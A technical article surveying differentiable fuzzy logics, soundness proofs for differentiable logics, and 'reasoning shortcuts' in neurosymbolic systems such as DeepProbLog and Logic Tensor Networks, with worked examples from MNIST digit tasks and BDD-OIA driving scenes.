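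A rule about all images covers far more objects than a computer can check at each training step. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, point out that evaluating such a rule on a sample gives up soundness, because the rule's truth value then depends on the sample.

### Where the arithmetic departs from logic

Each of the many fuzzy logics defines "and" as a *t-norm*, a function whose result doesn't depend on the order or grouping of its inputs, never decreases when an input increases, and equals *a* when the inputs are *a* and 1. The matching "or" follows from De Morgan's law. The table shows three common choices and what each "or" returns when both inputs are 0.5.

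| Logic | a and b | a or b | 0.5 or 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.5 |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 0.75 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 1 |

If A has the value 0.5, then "A or not A" and "A or A" both have inputs of 0.5 and 0.5, so they get the same score in every row. But the first is a tautology and should score 1, while the second means the same as A and should score 0.5. No function of those two numbers alone can get both right. Gödel logic gets "A or A" right, Łukasiewicz logic gets "A or not A" right, and product logic gets neither.

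Under Łukasiewicz logic, a contradictory set of sentences can be fully satisfied. The sentences "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B" cannot all be true, because each rules out one of the four truth assignments. But when A and B are both 0.5, all four score 1, so training on these rules cannot improve their scores. The same problem can occur with a consistent knowledge base. "A or B" and "A or not B" together entail A, yet both score 1 when A and B are 0.5. A network that outputs these values is a neural model of the two sentences under Łukasiewicz semantics but not under classical semantics.

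In the other two logics, an "or" scores 1 only if one of its parts is exactly 1, so this cannot happen. But sigmoid outputs never reach 1, and in product logic many low values can still combine into a score close to 1. An "or" of ten atoms with a value of 0.3 each, for example, scores 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. That is the correct probability that at least one of them is true if the atoms are independent, but it is far too high if they are ten descriptions of the same doubtful fact.

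The quantifier "for all" has its own difficulties. The table compares a rule that one object in a hundred clearly violates with a rule that a thousand objects almost satisfy.

| Aggregator | 99 objects at 1, one at 0 | 1,000 objects at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0 | 0.00004 |
| Formula above, p = 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Formula above, p = 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

In classical logic, one counterexample makes a universal rule false. The formula used in Logic Tensor Networks (LTNs) still gives a rule with one counterexample a high score, which is useful if the rule allows exceptions but misleading if it is meant to hold in every case.

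### Which way the gradient points

Training depends on the slope of the score as well as its value. For image 2, the network outputs a = 0.6 for "raven" and c = 0.2 for "black", which violates the rule. Training can repair this by raising c or lowering a, and the slopes of the score, 1 − a + ac, determine how strongly it does each. The push to raise c equals a, which is 0.6, and the push to lower a equals 1 − c, which is 0.8. Training therefore pushes the network more strongly toward "not a raven" than toward "black".

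If the two truth values follow only these slopes, the quantity a² − (1 − c)² stays constant, so we can calculate where they end up. "Raven" falls to 0 while "black" rises only to 0.47, which fully satisfies the rule. If the image showed a black raven in bright light, the network has learned to misclassify it. Van Krieken and colleagues mention a similar case that starts at 0.6 and 0.5 and could end at 0.3 for "raven" and 1 for "black". In a real network, the two predicates share weights with many other images, which can change the outcome.

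Other fuzzy implications correct the same two predictions differently:

| Implication | Formula | Push to raise "black" | Push to lower "raven" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach (product) | 1 − a + ac | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Kleene–Dienes | max(1 − a, c) | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − a + c, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 1 | 0 |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a | 1.67 | 0.56 |

All five formulas agree with classical logic at 0 and 1, and classical logic does not rank either of the two repairs above the other. Choosing a formula therefore adds an assumption that is not in the knowledge base.

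van Krieken and colleagues argue that lowering "raven" is usually the better guess, because most objects that are not black are not ravens either. They relate this to Carl Hempel's raven paradox, in which a white shoe counts as evidence that all ravens are black. But the preference has a cost. For an object that is clearly neither a raven nor black, the Reichenbach implication already scores 1, yet its push to lower "raven" is at full strength. Since such objects are so common, they can dominate training. van Krieken and colleagues therefore propose *sigmoidal* implications, which pass the score through an S-shaped curve so that the slopes become small where the rule is clearly satisfied.

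Some operators give no training signal for most inputs. The Łukasiewicz "for all" has a non-zero slope only if the average truth value exceeds (n − 1)/n. For ten objects with random truth values, the chance of this is one in 3.6 million.

### Experiments with handwritten digits

To see which operators work in practice, van Krieken and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with labels for only 1% of the images. Rules supplied information about the rest. One set covered pairs of images showing the same digit, for example "if x and y are both zeros, they are the same" and "if x is a zero and y is the same, y is a zero". A second set covered pairs whose digits add up to nine.

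| Configuration | Rules | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | none | 95.2% |
| All operators from product logic | same digit | 96.5% |
| All operators from Gödel logic | same digit | 95.3% |
| All operators from Łukasiewicz logic | same digit | 94.9% |
| All operators from Yager logic, p = 2 | same digit | 77.7% |
| Operators from different logics, plain gradient descent | both sets | 98.0% |

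Yager logics have a parameter p, and they range from Łukasiewicz logic at p = 1 to Gödel logic as p grows. In experiments by van Krieken and colleagues, adding correct rules with p = 2 made the network perform much worse than using no rules. Product logic worked best when a single logic supplied all the operators, but mixing operators from different logics gave the largest gains. Such mixtures no longer satisfy the usual logical laws, so training can give different results for two equivalent ways of writing a rule.

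With the rest of the mixture fixed, the Reichenbach implication gave 96.3%, Goguen 93.6% and Gödel 90.5%. Van Krieken and colleagues also measured how often the gradient pointed in the right direction. With the Gödel implication, which can only raise the conclusion's truth value, only 5% of the gradient went to conclusions that were true. They estimate that random guessing would achieve 10%.

With Reichenbach, the push on conclusions was 73% correct but made up only 9% of the total. The other 91% lowered the conditions, and 98% of that was correct, which does not beat chance. Two random digits are both zeros only 1% of the time, so lowering "x and y are both zeros" is right in 99% of cases without looking at the images, and van Krieken and colleagues set their threshold for beating chance at 99%.

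The gains are modest. Van Krieken and colleagues note that ladder networks, which use no logical rules, reached 98.9% with only 100 labelled images. The experiments compare fuzzy operators only with one another and with training without rules, so they do not show how a classically sound loss would have performed.

### Soundness proofs and conflicting requirements

Fuzzy logics belong to a broader class of *differentiable logics*, which turn formulas into functions that gradient descent can optimise. They differ even in which values represent truth. Natalia Ślusarz and colleagues developed a common language for these logics in *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023), so one can state a formula once and compare its translations. They also compared how well the logics make networks robust.

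DL2, one of these logics, translates a formula into a non-negative loss that is 0 if and only if the formula is true in classical logic. The loss for "a ≤ b" is max(a − b, 0), "and" adds losses, and "or" multiplies them. However, a loss of 0 does not indicate by what margin a formula is satisfied, so there is no natural loss for its negation, and DL2 has no general "not". Small losses can also mislead. For the constraint "the output is at most 0.3 or at least 0.7", an output of 0.5 misses both limits by 0.2, but its loss is only 0.04.

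In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) studied the soundness of these logics with Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They verified that established proof systems for several fuzzy logics are sound, and devised sound proof systems for DL2 and a restricted version of STL, a logic originally developed to specify signals over time. They also found and fixed errors in the literature.

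Soundness here has its usual meaning in logic, relative to the numerical semantics. It justifies formal reasoning about the formulas, but it does not guarantee that training will produce a network that satisfies them.

The proofs also run into a conflict between three properties that one would want "and" to have:

- *Idempotence*: "A and A" has the same value as A.
- *Associativity*: the grouping of conditions does not matter.
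- *Shadow-lifting*: the value rises when any one of the conditions improves, so that training gets credit for partial progress.

Affeldt and colleagues cite a proof by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no operation has all three. Familiar candidates each lack one:

| "And" as | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | yes | yes | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes |
| Average | yes | no | yes |

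The proof is short if shadow-lifting means that the value of a conjunction always rises strictly when either conjunct rises. Let a and b be different, and let x be the value of "a and b". By associativity and idempotence, "a and x" equals "(a and a) and b", which is x again. Replacing b with x therefore leaves the value unchanged, so x = b by shadow-lifting. Replacing a with x gives x = a in the same way. Then a = b, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

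STL's designers gave up associativity to get shadow-lifting. As *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) explains, "and" therefore has to take the whole list of conditions at once, and the common language leaves out implication. Affeldt and colleagues' sound proof system covers only the limiting case in which STL's "and" becomes the minimum, which lacks shadow-lifting. They argue that the original version is unlikely to have a proof system of the standard kind. So soundness is harder to establish for the version that suits training. Affeldt and colleagues also doubt that empirical comparisons, such as one by Flinkow and colleagues, can settle which logic is best for training.

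### When the rules are wrong

Exact agreement with the rules is a drawback when the rules are wrong, as the overly strict promoter rules were. White ravens exist, and a network that enforced "all ravens are black" without exception would misclassify them all.

A loss term can give way to the data instead. Take an image that certainly shows a raven and has the label "not black". Let c be the network's output for "black". With the usual logarithmic losses, the label contributes −ln(1 − c) and the rule contributes −λ ln c, where λ is the weight of the rule. The sum is lowest at

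$$c=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With λ = 0.1, the output is 0.09 and the network learns the exception. With λ = 10, it is 0.91 and the rule overrides the label. The quality of the compromise therefore depends on λ, which the knowledge base does not specify. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that each formula is in effect a separate objective, so a large knowledge base needs a lot of tuning.

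A fuzzy loss also takes little compute, since it needs only one arithmetic operation per connective. An exact probabilistic loss avoids the errors of fuzzy connectives by adding up the probabilities of all assignments that satisfy the rules, but 20 atoms already have about a million possible assignments.

### When true rules help

d'Avila Garcez and Odense offer a general argument that true background knowledge should help, whatever the encoding method. They treat the training labels as a knowledge base L and assume that there are finitely many possible inputs. A logical model of L is then a complete labelling of all inputs that agrees with the training labels. Exactly one of these, $M_{\text{true}}$, is also correct on all the other inputs.

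The argument needs two assumptions about the learning algorithm. First, given enough time, training must always reach some logical model of the knowledge base. Because training involves chance, it then reaches each model M with some probability P(M). Second, adding true rules L′ must rule out the models that violate L′ and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The probability of the intended solution then rises from $P(M_{\text{true}})$ to

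$$\frac{P(M_{\text{true}})}{P(M \text{ satisfies } L')}.$$

The denominator is less than 1 if training would sometimes have produced a model that violates the rules. Rules that already follow from the training labels exclude nothing, so they bring no benefit.

For example, suppose the training labels determine the label of every image except a photograph of a cat and a rotated copy of it. The added rule is that rotating an image does not change its label. The probabilities in the third column are invented for illustration.

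| Photograph | Rotated copy | Without the rule | With the rule, under both assumptions | If all diverted runs end in "no cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat (correct) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| cat | no cat | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| no cat | cat | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| no cat | no cat | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The rule excludes labellings with a total probability of 0.5, which doubles the probability of the correct labelling from 0.3 to 0.6 and that of the wrong labelling that satisfies the rule from 0.2 to 0.4. The argument supports every solution that satisfies the rules, whether or not it is the intended one.

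It also suggests what an unsound loss might do. Suppose the loss mistakenly accepts the second labelling as well. The accepted labellings then have a total probability of 0.8, and the correct one has a chance of 0.3/0.8 ≈ 0.38. This is lower than with a sound loss but higher than without the rule, so under these assumptions, a loss that accepts too much makes true rules less helpful but not harmful.

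Which rules help most depends on which solutions training tends to produce. d'Avila Garcez and Odense consider training that favours simple solutions, where a solution's complexity is the length of the shortest knowledge base that describes it completely. The most useful rules are then those that exclude many simple but wrong solutions. Relying on a spurious correlation, such as "cows stand on grass", can be one such solution, but a rule excludes it only if the correlation leads the network to violate the rule.

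d'Avila Garcez and Odense acknowledge that the second assumption may fail. New rules can change the shape of the loss in complicated ways and even make the intended solution less likely. The slopes of the fuzzy implications show how this can happen. Suppose the network currently outputs 0.6 for "cat" on the photograph and 0.2 on the rotated copy. In product logic, the rotation rule, applied in both directions, lowers the first value with a push of 0.6 and raises the second with a push of only 0.2. If the outputs follow these slopes, they end at "no cat" for both images. The last column of the table shows what happens if every run that the rule diverts ends this way: the correct labelling gains nothing, and the wrong one that satisfies the rule rises from 0.2 to 0.7.

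## Digit sums and driving scenes, where exact logic permits wrong concepts

Fuzzy connectives can give two equivalent rules different scores, and some accept truth values that match no logical model. Other systems also recognise concepts with a neural network but avoid both faults by reasoning over those concepts with exact probabilities. These systems can still be right for the wrong reason, as happened in 29 of 30 runs of one experiment with handwritten digits. This suggests that faulty logic is not the main source of wrong reasons.

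### Exact reasoning about uncertain concepts

The standard test is MNIST-Addition. Each example consists of two images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and a label that gives their sum. The digits are the concepts. They are not labeled individually, so the network has to infer from the sums which digit each image shows.

DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, does this in two stages. A network called the *concept extractor* assigns each image a probability for every digit. A reasoning layer with no trainable weights then adds up the probabilities of all digit pairs that produce a given sum:

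$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c\,:\,\beta(c)=y}p(c\mid x)$$

Here x is the input, c is a combination of concept values, and β(c) is the label that the rules assign to c.

Suppose the network assigns the left image a probability of 0.7 of being a 3 and 0.3 of being a 5, and the right image 0.2 of being a 3 and 0.8 of being a 5. The sum is 8 if the digits are 3 and 5 in either order, so its probability is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Training raises the probability of the correct sum, which it can do by favouring either order.

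The *semantic loss* turns the same total into a penalty, here −ln 0.62 ≈ 0.48. A separate part of the network predicts the label, and the penalty pushes concepts and label to agree with the rules. The network doesn't use the rules after training, so its predictions on new inputs may violate them. DeepProbLog keeps its reasoning layer after training, so it never predicts a label that the rules exclude.

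In both systems, the total depends only on which combinations satisfy the rules, so rewriting a rule in an equivalent form doesn't change the total. Both first compile the rules into a circuit that shares repeated parts of the sum, which often keeps the computation manageable, though not in the worst case. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepProbLog's reasoning layer as sound.

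### A perfect fit with the wrong meaning

Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a concept distribution that achieves the highest possible likelihood on the training set but differs from the true concept distribution. The first condition separates shortcuts from ordinary errors. A network that confuses 4s and 9s because it was trained on too few of them will improve with more training. A network with a shortcut already predicts the training labels as well as any network can, so changing its concepts cannot improve its fit to those labels.

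Exclusive-or is the smallest example. The input is two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label is 1 if exactly one of them shows a 1. If the same network reads each image separately, it can interpret the two symbols in four ways:

| Reading of "0" and "1" | Label for 0, 0 (correct: 0) | Label for 0, 1 (correct: 1) | Label for 1, 1 (correct: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
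| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two readings fit perfectly. The second swaps 0 and 1, but no amount of exclusive-or data can reveal the error.

A network that looks at both images at once has more freedom, because its reading of one image can depend on the other. For example, it could report "0, 1" whenever the two images differ and "0, 0" whenever they match. Of the 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign a reported pair to each true pair, 16 give every label correctly. These are the intended reading and 15 shortcuts.

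Marconato and colleagues generalise this count. Let α be a mapping from the true concepts g to the concepts the network reports. If the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the label, the number of mappings that fit the data perfectly is

$$\sum_{\alpha}\mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Subtracting 1 for the intended mapping gives the number of deterministic shortcuts, in which the network outputs one definite combination for each true combination.

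If the data contain every combination and the network can learn any mapping, the sum becomes a product. If $n_y$ combinations lead to the label y, the network can map each of them to any of the $n_y$ without changing the label, which gives $n_y^{n_y}$ possible mappings. The product over all labels is 2² × 2² = 16 for exclusive-or with two bits, 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 with three bits, and about 5 × 10⁷⁸ for MNIST-Addition.

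### Digits with correct sums

These numbers count the shortcuts that exist. To measure how often networks learn one, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, a network with the semantic loss and a Logic Tensor Network on three-bit exclusive-or and on MNIST-Addition. The training data contained every combination of concepts. They repeated the training from different random starts until they had 30 nearly optimal networks for each method, then checked how many had learned a shortcut.

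| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or, three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST-Addition | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, with each concept read separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the exclusive-or task, the networks even received the true bits as input instead of images, and still reported different ones.

Using the same network to read each concept separately solved both tasks. It worked for addition because the data include pairs of equal digits. If two 7s must add up to 14, the network has to read each as a 7. It worked for exclusive-or because the task used three bits. Swapping 0 and 1 in all three reverses the label, so the swap doesn't fit the data. With only two bits, the swap would leave the label unchanged and still fit the data.

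Marconato and colleagues then biased the data. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the training set contains only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, half made up of even digits and half of odd ones. The even pairs are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, in either order. A network that reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3 gets all of these sums right.

If the network reads a 6 as t, the equations require it to read 0 as 6 − t, 4 as 10 − t, 8 as t + 2 and 2 as 8 − t. These are all digits only for t from 1 to 6, so the even digits allow six readings. The odd digits also allow six, so 36 combinations fit the data, of which 35 are shortcuts. The paper's appendix gives seven readings for each group and 49 in total, but its printed equations allow only six for each group.

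The next table gives F1 scores averaged over ten runs. An F1 score combines the share of a system's answers for a class that are correct with the share of that class's members that the system finds. A perfect score is 100. All the networks process each image separately.

| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels (sums) | 85.1 | 99.3 | 98.1 |
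| Concepts (digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Random guessing would identify about one digit in ten, so scores this close to zero mean that the networks confused the digits systematically, as in the exchange of even and odd digits. Two of the three methods still predicted almost all sums correctly. The fuzzy method matched or beat the exact ones on both measures, except that its label score was about one point lower than that of the semantic loss.

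### Pedestrians read as red lights

A second set of experiments used BDD-OIA, a collection of frames from driving videos. Each frame has labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and annotations for 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear. The rules link the concepts to the actions.

In a simplified version, the car has to stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The rule treats the two concepts alike, so a network that reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian still makes the right decision on every frame. Its training loss is the same as that of a network that labels them correctly, even when the training data includes all four combinations of pedestrians and red lights.

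The swap becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts under another rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

| In front of the vehicle | What the network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule | Correct in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | red light only | stop | go | stop |
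| Red light only | pedestrian only | stop | stop | go |

The new rule is right and the reasoning layer applies it correctly, but the ambulance still drives at the pedestrian because the network's "pedestrian" concept no longer refers to pedestrians.

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of research on shortcuts, add that the network's explanations would also mislead, since its explanation for stopping for a pedestrian would cite a red light. Formal verification would mislead in the same way, because a proof that the car always stops when the network reports a pedestrian would actually show that it stops at red lights.

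The swap and the ambulance are illustrations. In their 2023 tests on the full BDD-OIA task, Marconato and colleagues measured how well DeepProbLog identified the concepts in general. They chose DeepProbLog because it is the only one of the three methods that guarantees that predictions comply with the safety rules.

| System | F1, actions | F1, concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
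| DeepProbLog with an entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| DeepProbLog with both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| CBM-AUC, which uses concept labels and no logical rules | 70.8 | 62.1 |

The entropy term encourages the network to use all concept values instead of only a few. Without concept labels, DeepProbLog predicted actions slightly better but recognised the concepts far worse. For some actions, it predicted the same combination of concepts for every training frame.

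An F1 score of 71 for actions is far from a perfect fit, so these networks do not strictly meet the definition of a shortcut. Some of their concept errors may be ordinary mistakes on a hard vision task. But concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points, so the network could recognise the concepts much better than it did when trained on actions alone. CBM-AUC matched or beat DeepProbLog with concept labels on both measures, even though it maps concepts to actions through a simple linear layer.

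### What leaves room for a shortcut

The counting formula contains four things that an engineer can change, and Marconato and colleagues identify each as a cause of shortcuts.

The rules determine β. If the label is 2A + B for two bits A and B, each label corresponds to exactly one combination of bits, so no shortcut exists. If the label is "A or B", three combinations share the label 1, and the network can confuse them without penalty.

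*The data* determine which g the condition has to hold for. Suppose the only training sums are 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9, and the network reads each image separately. There are six ways to split 5 into two digits and ten ways to split 9, so 60 readings fit the data. In one of them, the network reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 to the data removes every shortcut, because 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the reading of 5, and the other sums then fix the readings of 2, 3 and 4.

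*The loss* determines what counts as a perfect fit. The formula requires only correct labels, but a training objective can also require, for example, that the network reconstruct the image from its concepts.

*The network* determines which mappings α are possible. A network that reads each digit separately can't produce most of them. Separate reading is easy when each concept has its own image. But a driving scene shows pedestrians and traffic lights in the same frame, and a network that takes the whole frame as input can base either concept on either object.

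The overview describes a simple test by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth for networks that read each part of the input separately. A task passes if, when all parts show the same concept, changing that concept changes the label. Sums pass because two 3s give 6 and two 4s give 8, but exclusive-or with two bits fails because two 0s and two 1s both give 0. For tasks that pass, the error on concepts is at most a constant multiple of the k-th root of the error on labels, where k is the number of parts. With two digits, a label error of 1% would correspond to a concept error on the order of 10%, so the labels have to be very accurate before the concepts are. The training data also have to cover the relevant pairs. MNIST-EvenOdd uses sums but includes no pair of equal digits, and its shortcuts remain.

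### Checking the rules before training

All four causes are visible before training, so one can look for shortcuts then. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this search as a constraint satisfaction problem, like a sudoku. The unknowns are the concepts that the network's outputs stand for, and the constraints come from the rules and the training labels. A task is free of shortcuts if the intended solution is the only one.

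In their first example, four outputs $n_0$ to $n_3$ should stand for the digits 0 to 3. The constraints are that $n_0$ and $n_3$ add up to 3, and that $n_1$ and $n_2$ do too. If every output has to stand for a different digit, one pair must be 0 and 3 and the other 1 and 2. There are two ways to distribute these between the pairs and two orders within each, which makes eight solutions. Adding the constraint that $n_1$ stands for 1 leaves two. (The paper gives four, which is the number when two outputs may share a digit.)

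Takemura and colleagues prove that a task can be free of shortcuts only if swapping two concepts never turns one solution into another. This condition is not sufficient, because rotating three or more concepts can still turn one solution into another. For example, suppose three outputs each take the value 0, 1 or 2, and each must be one more than the one before it, with 0 following 2. The solutions are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping any two digits breaks a constraint, but rotating all three gives two shortcuts.

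Their verification algorithm therefore searches for alternative solutions with *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming designed to list all solutions of a problem. They prove that the algorithm is sound and complete, meaning that it reports a task as free of shortcuts if and only if the task has none. If it finds alternatives, a repair algorithm adds constraints that exclude them one after another, which takes at most k rounds for k alternatives. In the example with four outputs, k is 7, but two constraints are enough, namely that $n_1$ stands for 1 and $n_0$ stands for 0.

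A constraint such as "$n_1$ stands for 1" is in effect a concept label, and someone has to look at the images to supply it. Takemura and colleagues show that in favourable cases the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternatives. But they also show that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means that probably no algorithm is fast on all tasks, and that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. For larger tasks, the overview recommends countrss, a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts instead of listing them and assumes that the network reads each concept separately.

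### Remedies and their limits

**Concept labels** are the most direct remedy. In MNIST-EvenOdd, labelling the 4s and 9s was not enough in practice, though it should be in theory, because the value a model assigns to 4 determines the values of the other even digits, and the value it assigns to 9 determines those of the other odd digits. The table gives F1 scores for sums, then digits.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Network |
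|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for 4s and 9s | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy term and labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

A model that recognised only the two labelled digits, 4 and 9, would have a concept score of about 20. With concept labels alone, DeepProbLog and the Logic Tensor Network scored below that, so they had not learned even those digits. The semantic loss scored about 20, as if it had learned only the 4s and 9s. Training can therefore fail to find the correct solution even when it is the only one in theory.

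Combining concept labels with an entropy term worked well for two of the methods. The semantic loss never got above 61.5, probably because its separate layer for predicting labels can compensate for wrong concepts. Hyperparameters may also have mattered, since Marconato and colleagues chose them for label accuracy, as is usual in the field.

In BDD-OIA, concept labels improved the concepts but lowered action accuracy by three points. They did not help with left turns, where the annotations were poor. The overview mentions foundation models as a cheaper source of annotations but warns that they mispredict even basic concepts. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires annotations for every combination of concepts.

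**Reconstruction** requires a second network to redraw the input from the concepts. This penalises a network that gives different digits the same label, because the label no longer determines which one to draw. For exclusive-or with three bits, it reduces the number of perfectly fitting mappings from 65,536 to 4! × 4! = 576. It does not prevent swaps, because a network that consistently swaps the labels of 4 and 9 can redraw both digits just as well. This would explain why reconstruction did not help on its own in MNIST-EvenOdd.

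Training on several tasks at once gave the best results. In MNIST-AddMul, the training pairs are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. A network that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4 still gets every sum right. With products alone, the network must read 0 correctly, but it can swap 1 and 3 and read 2 as any digit. Only the correct reading gives the right sums and products.

| MNIST-AddMul (sums or products / digits) | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Network |
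|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Products only | 100 / 37.6 | 100 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Both | 100 / 99.8 | 100 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

Training on both tasks worked for all three methods without any concept labels, but it requires a second task that uses the same concepts and breaks the symmetries of the first. Arithmetic has many such tasks. For the car, the second task would need to include situations in which the right action for a pedestrian differs from the right action for a red light, such as the ambulance's emergencies.

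**Ensembles** can reveal a shortcut but do not remove it. One trains several networks to high label accuracy and compares the concepts they report. If the labels leave a concept open, different networks are likely to settle on different readings, and disagreement is a sign that users should not rely on that concept. The overview names BEARS as a method built on this idea. Agreement is only weak evidence that the concept is correct. Suppose five networks learn exclusive-or with two bits, and each is equally likely to find the correct reading or the swap. All five agree in one case out of 16, and in half of those cases they agree on the swap. If training favors one reading, as it may well do, agreement on a wrong one becomes more common.

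A single network often cannot represent the same uncertainty. Suppose the exclusive-or label is 1, so the bits are (0, 1) or (1, 0). An uncertain network should give each pair a probability of 0.5. But DeepProbLog's extractor, as used in these experiments, predicts each bit independently. If it gives each bit a probability of 0.5 of being 1, all four possible pairs get 0.25, and the correct label gets only 0.5. To raise the label's probability, training has to make the network confident in one of the two correct pairs, although the data support both equally. Averaging the predictions of several networks avoids this, because the average can give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each.

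**Prototypes** are a more recent approach. Takemura and colleagues describe the prototypical architectures that Andolfi and Giunchiglia proposed in 2025 as encouraging models to rely on correct internal evidence. Prototype methods generally classify an input by its similarity to reference examples. This makes it hard for a model to read a 4 that looks like the reference 4s as a 9, even when the sums allow it. This approach also depends on people to provide correct concept labels for the reference examples.

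In 2023, Marconato and colleagues concluded that there was no general method for avoiding shortcuts. The 2026 overview still lists finding effective remedies without significant annotation costs as an open problem.

### Does unsound logic make shortcuts more likely?

Soundness does not prevent shortcuts. DeepProbLog's reasoning layer is exact, yet 29 of its 30 near-optimal networks for MNIST-Addition had learned a shortcut. An encoding map may pair an output with the atom "this image shows a 4" without ensuring that the output is on when the image shows a 4. A network that swaps its digits and adds them correctly satisfies every rule on every training input, so its fidelity to the rules there is 1, and proving the encoding sound would not reveal the swap.

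Odense and d'Avila Garcez claim only that an unsound encoding may make matters worse, which could still be true. Marconato and colleagues compare exact and fuzzy methods, but none of their experiments varies soundness while holding the rest fixed. The methods also differ in their training objectives and in how they predict labels, and either difference could matter more than soundness. On MNIST-Addition, the fuzzy method produced shortcuts in every run, compared with 96.7% for DeepProbLog and 82.9% for the semantic loss. The gap between the two exact methods is almost as large as the gap between the semantic loss and the fuzzy method. On MNIST-EvenOdd, all three failed equally, and with an entropy term and concept labels, the fuzzy method recognised the digits best.

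There is also a theoretical reason to expect similar results, because Marconato and colleagues prove that the three methods share all their deterministic shortcuts. If a network predicts one combination with certainty and the rules derive the correct label from it, DeepProbLog gives this label a probability of 1, the semantic loss is 0 and the fuzzy score is 1, because fuzzy connectives agree with classical logic when all inputs are 0 or 1. The bias in fuzzy gradients is not always a symptom of unsoundness, since an exact loss can have it too. For a single rule "if A then C" with independent atoms, the exact probability is 1 − a + ac, which is also the formula in product logic. An exact loss therefore pushes "raven" down and "black" up in the same proportion as a product-logic loss.

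The claim becomes more plausible for encodings that are further from classical logic. Under Łukasiewicz logic, a network that outputs 0.5 for both bits fully satisfies the exclusive-or rules for either label, if the rules are written as "or" clauses. If another part of the network predicts the label directly from the image, the answers can all be right while the concepts carry no information. The exact semantic loss would penalise the same outputs by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Here unsoundness adds a way to be right for the wrong reasons that exact logic excludes. The Logic Tensor Networks in the experiments used product logic, which doesn't have this particular flaw.

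An encoding that derives wrong labels from certain concepts can do more harm. Suppose an engineer wants exclusive-or but the fixed reasoning layer computes "or" by mistake. A network that sees both images can still get every label right, and the counting argument gives 1 × 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 ways to do it. All nine misread two 1s as two 0s, because the faulty layer would otherwise output 1. The correct layer allows 16 solutions with perfect labels, and one of them also has the right concepts. The faulty layer allows fewer shortcuts, 9 instead of 15, but no network can get both the labels and the concepts right with it.

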